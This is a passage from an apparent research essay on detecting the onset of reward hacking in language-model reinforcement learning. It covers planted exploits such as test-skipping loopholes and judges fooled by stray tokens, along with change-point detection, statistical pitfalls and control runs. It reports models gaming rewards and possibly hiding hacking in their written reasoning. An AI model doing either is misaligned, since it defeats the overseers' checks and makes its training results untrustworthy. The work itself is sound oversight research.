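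The rank correlation in the table is about −0.83, but with only six runs, chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. In follow-up runs, Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with different bonuses and report that the pattern held, but their figures for those settings show the reverse order. With a bonus of 0.3, the format shortcut had a higher odds ratio than the HealthBench lexical one (0.88 against 0.79), so it should have come first, but it began at step 316 and the lexical one at step 133. With a bonus of 1.0, the format shortcut again had the higher ratio (0.95 against 0.87) and again began later (step 262 against step 70).

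The difficulty of writing the three-part format probably matters more in that comparison. An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a shortcut is, and Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of hacking in the two settings where it never appeared to rarity. They publish no odds ratios for those two settings, though these would have been a useful test.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured rarity directly. They trained a small model on mathematics problems against language-model judges that already had flaws. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each such pattern they calculated its exposure:

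exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

A pattern's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards it receives per step. For example, a pattern that appears in 2% of 256 responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. At least one pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so had the highest exposure. The pattern that fooled the judge most often was first in six of those runs, and the pattern the model produced most often was first in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps in the main runs.

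### Tasks, bonuses and models

The difficulty of the honest task also matters, but its effect varies by design. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the starting model solved about 17% of the time, and never on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. On hard problems, as with the run_tests() loophole, few correct answers compete with the hack, and here a hack got about 2.6 times the weight it got on easy problems.

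Prime Intellect found that tasks could be too easy as well as too hard. When the visible reward required every rule at once, which the model almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 47 steps with only the easiest rule active, and 77 with seven rules, on which the model could gradually improve. Each configuration has only one figure, so small differences mean little.

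The two results are compatible because the hacks are rewarded differently. In Lyu and colleagues' setup, a hack gets the same reward as a correct answer, so a model that can already solve the problem gains nothing by hacking. The run_tests() loophole works the same way. Prime Intellect's hidden word and CHERRL's bonus add to the ordinary reward, so hacking can still increase the model's reward even when the model solves the honest task. A signal tested on only one of these types may not work on the other. Reward variance, for example, should behave quite differently if hacks replace failures than if they add a bonus to good answers.

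The training recipe also affects the onset. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach 50%. They also used a simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 97% compared with four baseline orderings. One recipe with less than half the usual learning rate seems never to have reached 50%. Its median onset was the same in every random split of its ten runs, as expected if the last step was recorded as the onset for these runs.

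Some attempts to plant an exploit fail for less obvious reasons. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on Djinn with several variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the run EleutherAI shows, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. EleutherAI suspects that these models don't readily transfer a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another.

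Yet Deng et al. and Wang et al. got smaller Qwen 3 models to hack without such instructions. One likely reason is that their runs offered the same exploit on every problem. If Djinn's 26 exploit types are spread evenly over its problems, each type covers about 29 of them, so the model has far fewer chances to be rewarded for any given hack, and the hack is less likely to spread. Varied exploits may make a test bed more realistic, but they also make it harder to get a model to hack at all.

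### Shortcuts past the search phase

When reinforcement learning doesn't produce hacking, researchers often induce it. After failing to produce hacking this way, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, both a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still found about 25%, but Qwen found less than 5%.

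That experiment gives some evidence about which models generalise hacking, but little about early warning in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning shows the model finished hacks and trains it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a hack first, and the hack's reward advantage then limits how fast it spreads. Signals such as reward variance are missing from fine-tuning because nothing is scored.

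Other teams keep the reinforcement learning but make the hack easier to find. Lyu and colleagues mixed the 14 patterns into a short round of fine-tuning beforehand, because their model hardly ever produced them by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses contained one, which is about one every 36 steps at 256 responses a step. Their three control runs without this seeding showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

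In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used open models to try to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic study of hacking in production training. They compared two ways of teaching the models about exploits. Their coding tasks had three known exploits, one of which ends the program before the tests run. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack at most settings. The team also tried training the models on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described the exploits, then running reinforcement learning without hints. With this method, both Olmo models learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models did not.

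The second approach shows how seeding can distort a test of early warning. After reading the documents, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the untreated models. The seeded models still hacked very rarely before reinforcement learning. An alarm based on whether a model knows about the loophole could therefore go off at step 0 in all four models, although only two went on to hack. In an unseeded run, the same alarm might go off when the model first works out the loophole, when a warning could be useful.

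A seeded run can still test signals that respond to the spread of a hack, because the hack spreads under ordinary reinforcement learning. It can't test how a signal behaves while the model is searching for a hack, and most of a long lead time would have to come from that period.

### How closely do planted exploits resemble real ones?

A single known exploit with a clean label probably gives a sharper onset than production training does. Suppose an environment contains ten loopholes, and the share of applicable rollouts that exploit each one takes about 92 steps to rise from 1% to 50%, as in the earlier model with g = 0.05. If all ten start to spread together, the overall hack rate rises just as steeply. If they start 40 steps apart, it rises over more than 400 steps, and there may be no single step that is clearly the onset. An alarm tuned to sudden changes could work well when the loopholes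 spread together but badly when they are staggered.

One exploit can also replace another, as happened in some of the runs of Lyu and colleagues. In three runs, the second exploit took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. An alarm before the second exploit takes over might be a late response to the first or an early warning of the second.

Production training is messier still. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 post by Anthropic reporting that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. One could test signals directly on such environments by training on many that are known to be vulnerable, without fixing them. The hacks would be realistic and varied, and the model would have to find them without help. But the labels would depend on the developer's detectors, and loopholes that nobody had noticed would go uncounted. Such a run would better test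 whether a signal still works in real conditions, but it would give a less exact measure of how many steps of warning the signal provides.

Training settings that seem incidental can also change the signals. Golechha and colleagues varied the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. With a higher penalty, some models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The study used too few seeds to be confident that the penalty caused this. If it did, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could perform well in a test bed without a penalty but fail in one with it. The penalty also directly limits KL divergence, so a threshold on KL divergence has to be tested at the penalty the real run will use.

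The models in the reinforcement-learning experiments described here are small by frontier standards. Most have under 35 billion parameters, and only Golechha and colleagues used the largest, GPT-OSS 120B. A larger model may find a loophole sooner or be better at hiding that it uses one, so lead times measured on small models may not hold for larger ones.

### What a good test bed needs

A test bed should contain several different exploits, including some that the model never finds, so that an alarm that always sounds can't pass the test. It also needs a version with the loopholes closed, to count false alarms on otherwise identical runs. This version should leave the honest reward intact, because a model that can no longer earn any reward will produce strange training curves for reasons unrelated to hacking.

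Researchers should hold out some exploits while they choose signals and thresholds. Otherwise, a threshold that happens to fit the run_tests() loophole may seem to work for hacking in general. Splitting runs by seed isn't enough, because runs with different seeds in the same environment share the same exploit.

| Test bed | Exploits available in one run | Runs without a takeover | Loophole closed | Held back for testing |
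|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One | Two of eight settings | Training without the bonus | No exploits |
| Deng and colleagues | One | Probably one slow recipe | No such runs described | Training recipes |
| EleutherAI's Djinn | Up to 26 types | Most attempts without prompting | Secure checker | 13 exploit types |
| Prime Intellect | One word | A few settings, within 100 steps | Hidden weight of zero | No exploits |
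| Lyu and colleagues | 14 patterns | 24 of 36 main runs | One judge that is almost never fooled | Three judges |
| Golechha and colleagues | Three | GPT-OSS models trained on documents | Same training with hacks disabled | No exploits |

Djinn has the best structure for testing warning signals, but EleutherAI couldn't get enough hacking from it through reinforcement learning. Djinn's held-out exploits come from the fine-tuning experiment. Lyu and colleagues got both hacking and non-hacking runs from the same set-up, but only after seeding 14 patterns. They held out a set of judges, which shared those same patterns.

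As a practical compromise, researchers could combine a few exploits that models find unaided with others that they rarely find, and run each environment with the loopholes open and closed. They could tune an alarm on some of the exploits and then test it once on the rest. They should also run some environments without hints or seeding, even if most of those runs end without hacking, to see how the signal behaves while the model is still searching for an exploit.

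## How can one tell whether the signal moved before the hacking did?

When researchers plant the exploit themselves, they can date the onset, and what remains is to compare it with a date for the signal. The comparison has four stages:

1. Date the signal's change, using only data that existed at that point in the run.
2. Date the onset with a separate rule that doesn't use the signal.
3. Subtract the alarm step from the onset step within each run.
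4. Look at how the lead times vary across seeds.

Before running any detector on their training logs, Wang and colleagues removed the clean reward, the bonus, the reference onset and the labels that mark the shortcut. They did this to keep the first two dates independent.

The lead has to be calculated within each run, because averaging the curves first can create a lead that no single run has. Suppose that in each of ten runs the signal and the hack rate jump from 0 to 1 at the same step, which is 100 in the first run, 110 in the second, and so on up to 190. The lead is zero in every run. But if the threshold is 0.2 for the signal and 0.5 for the hack rate, the average signal crosses its threshold at step 110 and the average hack rate at step 140, which looks like a lead of 30 steps.

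This artefact probably explains little of the 40-step lead that Beigi and colleagues read from their averaged curves, because their signal threshold was between a third and a half of the way up the signal's rise and their hacking threshold was about 38% of the way up the rise in hack rate. The averaged curves don't show whether the lead was 40 steps in every run or, for example, 100 steps in some runs and −20 in others.

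The fourth stage has to include runs in which the alarm was late or never came. Wang and colleagues' reasoning monitor flagged something in only three of six runs. Its dating errors total 217 steps over those three runs, with the three misses listed separately, while their best detector's errors total 120 steps over all six. Comparing only the totals therefore understates the gap between the two.

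### Dating the change in the signal

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the signal crosses a fixed threshold and, usually, stays past it for several steps. A rule that requires three consecutive steps above 0.1 is met only at the third, so dating the alarm to the first overstates the usable lead time by two steps. Fixed thresholds work well if the signal starts at about the same level in every run and moves a long way. They miss shifts that are small compared with the step-to-step noise.

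CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, catches such shifts by adding up small deviations until they amount to something. First, one converts each reading of the signal into a z-score, which is its distance from a baseline average measured in baseline standard deviations. Then one updates a running total at every step:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is subtracted each time so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate, and the total can never fall below zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 4.5, eight readings give:

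| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| z − 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

The signal shifted at step 4, and the alarm went off at step 8. No single reading was more than 1.8 standard deviations from the baseline, so an alarm with a fixed threshold of two standard deviations would never have gone off.

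The delay depends largely on the size of the shift. From step 4 on, the readings average 1.5, so each adds about 1.0 to the total, which passes 4.5 after about five readings. If the signal had shifted by only one standard deviation, each reading would have added about 0.5 and the alarm would have taken about nine. Lowering the threshold h shortens the delay but lets noise set off the alarm more often. Even with h = 4.5, a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed noise gives about one false alarm every 560 steps, enough to affect about a third of healthy runs of 230 steps. False alarms are usually more frequent with training metrics, because a high reading at one step tends to follow a high reading at the step before.

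Many quantities change quickly in the first steps of a run, so an average over those steps may be a poor baseline for normal behaviour later. Readings taken at the same step in earlier control runs are a better one.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that CUSUM-type methods are effective when one has a likelihood model, meaning a formula for how probable each reading is. Reward curves and similar summaries often lack one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is an alternative that compares the whole distribution of recent values with that of earlier ones. It uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can detect a change in spread even if the average does not change.

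### Finding the change with hindsight

Offline segmentation uses the complete series. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) divides these methods into three parts: a cost function that measures how badly a segment fits, a search over possible breaks, and a constraint on the number of breaks. The usual cost for a change in level is the sum of squared distances from each segment's average.

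Treating the eight readings above as one segment gives a cost of 4.21. A break after step 3 lowers the total to 0.71, compared with 1.06 for a break after step 2 and 2.11 for a break after step 4. The best single break is therefore between steps 3 and 4, where the shift happened. CUSUM raised its alarm four steps later, but it used only the readings available at the time, whereas the segmentation needed some later readings to find the break.

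If hacking had begun at step 7, the signal would have moved three steps before it and the alarm would have come one step after. Only the alarm counts toward lead time, because the segmentation dates the signal's move in hindsight, when nobody can act on it. That date can still show whether the signal moved before the hacking began. If the signal moved before the hacking but the alarm came after, it may need a better alarm rule.

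Segmentation can also give a meaningless date. If a signal drifts upward in a straight line for 200 steps, the best single break in its level is at step 100. If the same drift continues to step 400, the best break moves to step 200, so the date depends on when the run ended.

Bayesian online changepoint detection is a middle way. It runs live, like CUSUM, but gives probabilities instead of a single total. In the version by Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, the algorithm tracks the time since the last change, which they call the "run length" (it has nothing to do with a training run). At each step it holds a probability for every possible value of that time. When a new reading arrives, it does three things:

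1. It multiplies each probability by how well the readings since that supposed change predicted the new one.
2. It moves most of the result to a time one step longer, and a fixed fraction to zero. The fraction is the assumed chance of a change at any step, such as 1 in 200.
3. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

A workable rule for turning these probabilities into an alarm is to trigger it when the probability of a change within the last ten steps exceeds 90%, ignoring the first ten steps of the run. If the assumed chance of a change is the same at every step, the probability that a change happened at the current step always equals that chance, whatever the data, so an alarm based on it would never go off. The assumed chance should stay constant, because if someone raises it around the step where hacking usually starts, the alarm will tend to go off there even if the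 signal carries no information.

### Errors that create a lead

Several common ways of handling the data make the signal look earlier than it was or the onset of hacking look later. Most of them let information from later in the run affect the values assigned to an earlier point.

Smoothing a signal with future steps can make it appear to move earlier than it did. A centred average replaces each reading with the mean of the readings on both sides of it. If a signal jumps from 0 to 1 at step 100 and the alarm threshold is 0.3, a 21-step centred window makes the smoothed signal pass the threshold at step 96, four steps before the jump. A 21-step window that uses only past readings makes it pass at step 106. Some methods use only forward-looking windows. For example, *MLREF* (2026), a method for designing reward functions, averages each step with the steps after it, but it treats both of the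 curves it compares in the same way. If only the signal is smoothed this way, its measured lead over the hacking grows by up to the length of the window. Smoothing only the hack rate with a backward-looking window has a similar effect, because it delays the measured onset of hacking.

Dividing a signal by its maximum, or computing z-scores from the run's overall average, uses readings that don't exist yet at the time of the alarm. The logs that Wang and colleagues gave their detectors contain a mild case, because they divided every visible score in a run by the run's largest score if that was above 1. An answer with a perfect clean score and the 0.5 bonus scores 1.5, so if one such answer appears at any point in a run, all the run's visible scores shrink by a third from the first step. This does little harm there because their detectors read finished runs, but in a test of early warning it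 would leak later information into earlier readings.

The reasoning monitor that Wang and colleagues tested examined three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, then dated the onset of hacking to the earliest suspicious step that later steps supported. In the format run it chose step 283, which was 18 steps before the reference onset. The run lasted at least until step 443, the latest candidate onset, so the samples were at least 29 steps apart if they covered the whole run. A live monitor that waited for support from the next sample could not have raised the alarm before about step 312, 11 steps after the reference onset. Their detection agent had even more hindsight, since it compared early and late parts of the log before choosing a date. Its best version dated two onsets five and six steps before the reference, but neither date counts as a warning because the agent had already seen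 the later steps.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for their signal in the model's internal activations. They found the directions in the step-200 model's activations that were associated with high probe scores, then measured those directions at every earlier checkpoint. The three parts of the signal appeared near steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the same parts appeared in the direct questioning (27, 47 and 103). But hacking set in near step 164, so the directions came from a model that was already hacking and were not available at step 22. The result shows that something in the model changed early, but showing that it would work as an alarm would require extracting the directions from one run and applying them, unchanged, to another.

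Teams often log a signal at every step if it takes little compute but measure the hack rate only at saved checkpoints, which makes the signal's lead look longer than it is. If checkpoints are 20 steps apart and the hack rate crosses the threshold at step 181, the recorded onset is step 200 and the measured lead is 19 steps too long. The error is about 9.5 steps on average, and using more seeds doesn't remove it because it's never negative. Teams can measure both quantities on the same schedule or report the onset as an interval, in this case from step 181 to step 200. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by recording the hack rate at every step. If the signal is measured less often because it takes more compute, as with a probe, the measured lead is too short.

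Some signals are simply functions of the hack rate. The variance of a fixed hacking bonus, for example, depends only on the hack rate and reaches half its maximum when the hack rate is 14.6%. In the earlier model, where the log-odds of hacking grow by 0.05 a step, the hack rate takes another 35 steps to reach 50%. An alarm set at half the maximum variance would therefore reliably lead a 50% onset by 35 steps, but only because the alarm and the onset are two thresholds on the same curve. A 14.6% threshold on the hack rate itself would give the same lead.

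A probe can become circular too, if it uses the model's answers about its own latest outputs, since those outputs contain more hacks as hacking spreads. Beigi and colleagues guarded against this by asking about the same problems and solutions at every checkpoint, so any change in the answers had to come from the model.

Someone who knows when hacking began can choose a threshold that gives almost any lead. Suppose entropy falls in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.1 over 200 steps in every run, and hacking begins at step 150. A threshold of 0.3 gives a lead of 50 steps, and a threshold of 0.4 gives 100. Choosing the signal afterward creates the same problem, since a training dashboard may show dozens of curves and a few will happen to turn shortly before hacking begins. As with held-out exploits, fixing the signal, direction, smoothing and threshold on separate tuning runs protects against this.

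### Why correlating the two curves doesn't settle it

Lagged cross-correlation compares the whole curves, so it doesn't require dating when each one moved. For each lag τ, one computes the correlation between the signal at step t and the hack rate at step t + τ. *Evaluation of Directed Causality Measures and Lag Estimations in Multivariate Time-Series* describes using the lag with the strongest correlation as an estimate of the delay. A peak at τ = 30 would suggest that the signal leads by 30 steps.

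The same paper warns that most methods of this kind need stationary series, whose average and variance don't change over time. Training curves are rarely stationary. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning on small budgets, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Any other quantity that drifted steadily through that run would correlate strongly with the reward, even if the two were unconnected.

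The lag with the highest correlation is no more reliable than the correlation itself. If both curves are straight rising lines, their correlation is exactly 1 at every lag, provided the averages are recomputed for each overlapping stretch. A little noise will then make one lag's correlation the highest by chance. Taking the maximum over many lags, as *MLREF* does when it assigns credit to parts of a reward function, also inflates the correlation compared with using a lag fixed in advance.

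Neuroscience has a well-documented case of this mistake. Researchers had reported that many neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode how valuable an animal expects each action to be. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The standard test classified 42% of them as encoding an action's value, while chance should have produced slightly under 10%. The test treated every trial as independent evidence, but the firing rates and the values both changed slowly, so neighbouring trials carried mostly the same information. The same is true of neighbouring steps among the 200 in a training run.

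One can first remove the trend by correlating the changes from one step to the next instead of the levels. Pre-whitening is more thorough. *Temporal cross‐correlation between influenza‐like illnesses and invasive pneumococcal disease in The Netherlands* fitted a model that predicted weekly counts of flu-like illness from their own past, passed the weekly pneumococcal counts through the same model, and correlated what was left over. Any remaining correlation could no longer come from the shared seasonal pattern.

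Pre-whitening suits the Dutch data much better than it suits reward hacking. The counts for elderly patients covered ten winters, so there were ten rises and falls to compare. A training run usually has one takeover, so once the trend is removed, that run provides only one event as evidence about timing. More evidence has to come from additional runs, because extra steps in the same run don't help.

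The noise in the hack rate also changes as hacking spreads. With 256 independent rollouts, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points at a hack rate of 1% and about three points at 50%. After differencing, the largest movements therefore come from the middle of the rise, when it is too late for a useful warning.

### Granger tests

A Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, is stricter. It measures whether the signal's past improves a forecast of the hack rate beyond what the hack rate's own past already gives. One fits two equations, where h is the hack rate, x is the signal and p is the number of past steps included:

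h_t = a + b₁h_(t−1) + … + b_p h_(t−p) + error

h_t = a + b₁h_(t−1) + … + b_p h_(t−p) + c₁x_(t−1) + … + c_p x_(t−p) + error

If the second equation has clearly smaller errors, the signal "Granger-causes" the hack rate. Despite the name, this shows only that the signal helps predict the hack rate.

Trends and changing variance distort this test as well, because the usual significance calculation assumes stationary series and errors with constant variance. Rates measured by sampling create another problem. If the true hack rate is 2% and a batch of 256 happens to contain two hacks, the measured rate is 0.8%. A signal that responds to the same hacking at the same moment, but with less noise, will improve the forecast because it gives a better estimate of the current hack rate. It therefore passes the test even though it did not move before the hacking did.

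Beigi and colleagues ran a rough version of this comparison. They grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by current hack rate and probe score, then looked at the hack rate 20 steps later. Among checkpoints hacking in under 5% of rollouts, the later rate was 5% for low probe scores, 18% for middling scores and 37% for high scores. Among those hacking in 15–30% of rollouts, the corresponding rates were 25%, 48% and 63%.

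The result favours the probe, but the groups are wide. Checkpoints with hack rates of 0.5% and 4.9% both count as "under 5%". If the odds of hacking grow elevenfold in 20 steps, the first reaches about 5% and the second about 36%, so differences in starting hack rate alone could produce nearly the whole range in that group. This explanation works less well for the checkpoints at 15–30%, because at that growth rate even those with low probe scores should have ended far above 25%. The comparison also doesn't account for the step number or how fast the hack rate was already rising. Adding both to the forecast would be a simple improvement.

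### What counts as better than chance

To show that a lead isn't an accident, one needs to compare it with what an uninformative signal would have produced. One can shuffle the steps of one curve many times and count how often the shuffled version does as well, but shuffling destroys the slow drift that can produce accidental leads. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) warns that the resulting p-values are too low. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applies such a shuffle to unrelated random walks to measure how badly it fails.

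A better comparison keeps each curve intact and changes only how the curves line up. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes tests that shift a whole series in time, which preserves its internal structure. Shifting is awkward for a training run, however, because wrapping the end of the curve round to the start creates a jump that no run contains.

Epilepsy researchers face a similar problem, since a device that warns constantly will have warned before every seizure. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* keeps the alarms where they are and moves each seizure's onset to a random time between seizures. If the alarms predict the random onsets as well as the real ones, the method is no better than chance.

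Checking whether a signal predicts real onsets of reward hacking better than random ones would be too easy a test. If hacking in a given recipe usually begins around step 180, an alarm that always goes off at step 150 would do better on the real onsets than on onsets scattered evenly over the run, and would pass. *Seizure forecasting* points out that rejecting one model of chance doesn't prove skill. Its example is a predictor that issues random warnings with a minimum gap between them. A test against completely random warnings would reject chance because of the gap, even though the predictor has no skill. The comparison for reward hacking should therefore include how long training has been running, which even a useless signal can easily track.

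### An alarm at a fixed step

The signal should first be compared with an alarm that goes off at the same step in every run, whatever the signal's value. That step should be chosen on the same tuning runs as the signal's threshold, and both should then be evaluated on the test runs.

The average lead is the wrong basis for the comparison. If the fixed step equals the signal's average alarm step, the two average leads are identical by arithmetic, since each is the average onset minus the average alarm. What a good signal can do is go off earlier in runs where hacking comes early, and later where it comes late. This makes the leads more consistent. If A is the alarm step and O is the onset step, then:

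variance of lead = variance of O + variance of A − 2 × covariance of A and O

If the alarm always comes at the same step, the alarm time A doesn't vary, so the variance of the lead equals the variance of the onset time O. A signal gives more consistent leads than a fixed alarm only if the covariance of A and O is more than half the variance of A. A signal whose alarms vary widely but follow the onsets only loosely therefore gives less consistent leads than the fixed alarm does.

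Consistent lead times matter because an alarm can come too early as well as too late. An alarm 150 steps before hacking begins may send a reviewer to rollouts that contain nothing unusual. It helps to set a useful window in advance, such as 10 to 60 steps before onset, and count the runs in which the alarm falls inside it.

### Pairing each signal with another seed's onset

The second comparison subtracts the alarm time in one run from the onset time in a different run of the same recipe. This keeps the real alarm and onset times but breaks the link between them. If the leads look the same after the swap, the signal was tracking training time rather than hacking. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's critique led to a similar test in neuroscience. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* describes that test as comparing a neuron's activity with behavioural data from other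 sessions.

In a hypothetical example, three training runs that use the same recipe but different seeds begin hacking at steps 120, 180 and 240. In every run, a probe score and entropy each set off one alarm, and a fixed alarm goes off at step 150.

| Seed | Onset | Probe alarm | Probe lead | Entropy alarm | Entropy lead | Fixed-step lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 150 | −30 | −30 |
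| 2 | 180 | 145 | 35 | 152 | 28 | 30 |
| 3 | 240 | 215 | 25 | 148 | 92 | 90 |
| Average | 180 | 150 | 30 | 150 | 30 | 30 |

All three alarms lead by 30 steps on average, so a paper that reported only the average could present any of them as an early warning. But only the probe has a similar lead in every run, between 25 and 35 steps. Entropy and the fixed alarm are both late in the first run and very early in the third.

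The onsets of the three seeds can be swapped in two ways so that no seed keeps its own. Seeds 1, 2 and 3 take the onsets of seeds 2, 3 and 1 in the first swap, and those of seeds 3, 1 and 2 in the second. The probe's leads are 90, 95 and −95 steps in the first swap and 150, −25 and −35 in the second. Entropy's leads are 30, 88 and −28 steps in the first and 90, −32 and 32 in the second.

| Alarm and onset | Average lead | Range of leads | Alarms 10–60 steps before onset |
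|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, own onset | 30 | 25 to 35 | 3 of 3 |
| Probe, other seeds' onsets | 30 | −95 to 150 | 0 of 6 |
| Entropy, own onset | 30 | −30 to 92 | 1 of 3 |
| Entropy, other seeds' onsets | 30 | −32 to 90 | 2 of 6 |

Swapping onsets between seeds does not change the average lead for either signal, because it changes neither the average onset time nor the average alarm time. The test therefore has to use the spread of the leads or the share of leads inside the useful window. By those measures, the probe's lead disappears when its alarms are paired with onsets from other seeds, while entropy does exactly as well with the wrong onsets as with the right ones.

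Three seeds can illustrate the method but can't establish a result. There are only six ways to assign three onsets to three runs, including the true one. Even if the true assignment gives the most consistent leads, as it does for the probe, that would happen by luck one time in six. With four seeds there are 24 assignments, so that chance can fall to about 4%.

Runs whose onsets are swapped also have to share a training recipe. Suppose half of the runs use a high learning rate and begin hacking near step 100, and the other half use a low one and begin near step 200. KL divergence will probably rise faster at the high learning rate too, because each update is larger. Swapping onsets across the two groups makes the leads inconsistent, so KL divergence seems to predict hacking when it may only measure how fast the model is changing. Swapping onsets within each group avoids this problem.

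If all seeds of a recipe begin hacking at nearly the same step, the swap can't distinguish a good signal from one that only tracks the training step. An alarm set to a fixed step would then work about as well as any other for that recipe, so showing that a signal does better requires recipes where the onset varies.

In a related analysis, Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their probe score and misbehaviour on questions unrelated to coding rise together. They argue that this reflects a real link and not just a shared trend, because the score rises about 45 steps earlier. But an alarm set to go off at a fixed early step would also precede the misbehaviour, so the order alone doesn't rule out that the score only tracks how long training has run.

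Their reward-switching experiments are better evidence on this point. When they replaced the reward with random numbers partway through a run, the probe score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 within 70 steps. A signal that depended only on the number of training steps would have kept rising. But when they switched to the true reward, which soon suppressed hacking, the score stayed near 0.73, so it doesn't closely follow hacking either. Swapping hacking onsets between seeds would show whether the score follows the timing of when hacking first takes over.

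## How often does the signal raise an alarm when no hacking follows?

Swapping onsets between seeds uses only runs that hack, so it can't measure false alarms. A signal could closely follow the timing of hacking in every run that hacks and still go off in every run that doesn't. Counting false alarms requires control runs, and the count depends heavily on which runs are used as controls.

Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, as a detector by giving it the logs of their six hacking runs and asking it to find and date the hacking. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the agent running Haiku chose step 158, 302 steps before the reference onset, citing longer answers as evidence. In the format run, the agent running Opus chose step 121, 180 steps early, citing padded formatting. A rule that credits any date before onset would count both as warnings, but the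 agent may equally have been reacting to changes that any training on those tasks produces.

Wang and colleagues could have used their control runs to measure the detectors' false-alarm rate, but they report detector results only for the six runs that hacked, so it remains unknown.

### Four kinds of control run

The simplest control repeats the training with the loophole closed. It shows whether ordinary learning on the task sets off the alarm, so it is a fair test for entropy, KL divergence and response length. A probe for whether the model can name a flaw in its tests passes this control too easily, because there is no flaw to name, unless the model learned about the loophole before it closed. Beigi and colleagues' probe score stayed high after they switched to the true reward, so an alarm set at 0.35 would have kept sounding in a run with almost no hacking.

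A harder control leaves the loophole open and uses the runs in which the model never exploits it. These runs have the same prompts, scoring and starting model as the hacking runs, and the two kinds of run may differ little at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* simulated runs that began with the same share of answers accepted by the tests and the same share of hacks among those accepted, and varied only the make-up of the rejected answers. In one run, correctness rose briefly and then fell as hacks took over, while in another it kept rising and no hacking appeared. An alarm based on those two starting shares would have gone off in both runs or in neither.

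Runs that start identically can also diverge by chance, as Deng and colleagues found for the timing of onset. If one training recipe leads to hacking under only some seeds, the runs without hacking are the best controls available.

Researchers can't arrange such runs in advance, however, and some of them are near misses. A model might exploit a loophole in 3% of its rollouts for twenty steps and then stop. An alarm during that run counts as false because hacking never reached onset, but a reviewer who followed it up would find real hacks and could close the loophole. Near misses are therefore worth listing separately, using a limit on the hack rate that the team sets beforehand.

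Other studies take their controls from a different task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on various mixtures of hacking examples and ordinary instructions. It trained its monitor only on models whose data had either no hacking examples or nothing but hacking examples. Such a monitor can benefit from any difference between the two datasets, including topic and style, even one unrelated to hacking. The paper tested the monitor on models whose data contained 5% or 10% hacking examples, which is harder because most of their data was ordinary.

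Testing a general training metric on a different task can give almost any false-alarm rate. An alarm for answers longer than 1,000 tokens, tuned on short programs, would go off at step 1 of every run that trains a model to write long essays, but probably never in a run on multiple-choice questions. Neither result is much evidence of the false-alarm rate in the runs where the team means to use the alarm.

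The last kind of control is a run with large honest gains. Suppose a hack earns the same reward as a correct answer and everything else earns nothing. In one run, the share of correct answers rises from 20% to 80% over 100 steps. In another, it stays at 20% while the hack rate rises from 0% to 60% at the same pace. The average reward and its variance are the same in both runs at every step, so an alarm computed from those two quantities will go off in both runs or in neither, and will be wrong about one of them. Entropy and KL divergence have a similar problem, because a model that learns to solve its tasks also becomes more predictable and moves away from its starting point.

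Honest-gain controls are hard to find, partly because confirming that a gain is honest requires a trustworthy measure of the true reward. The unbiased HealthBench run of Wang and colleagues is a modest example, with a gain of under five points. Their unbiased run on instruction-following tasks gained even less, from 31.7 to 33.3 on a related benchmark.

| Control run | What it shares with a hacking run | Signals it tests hardest |
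|---|---|---|
| Loophole closed | Tasks and starting model | Signals that drift in any training, such as entropy |
| Loophole open but unused | Tasks, starting model and loophole | Probes for knowledge of the loophole |
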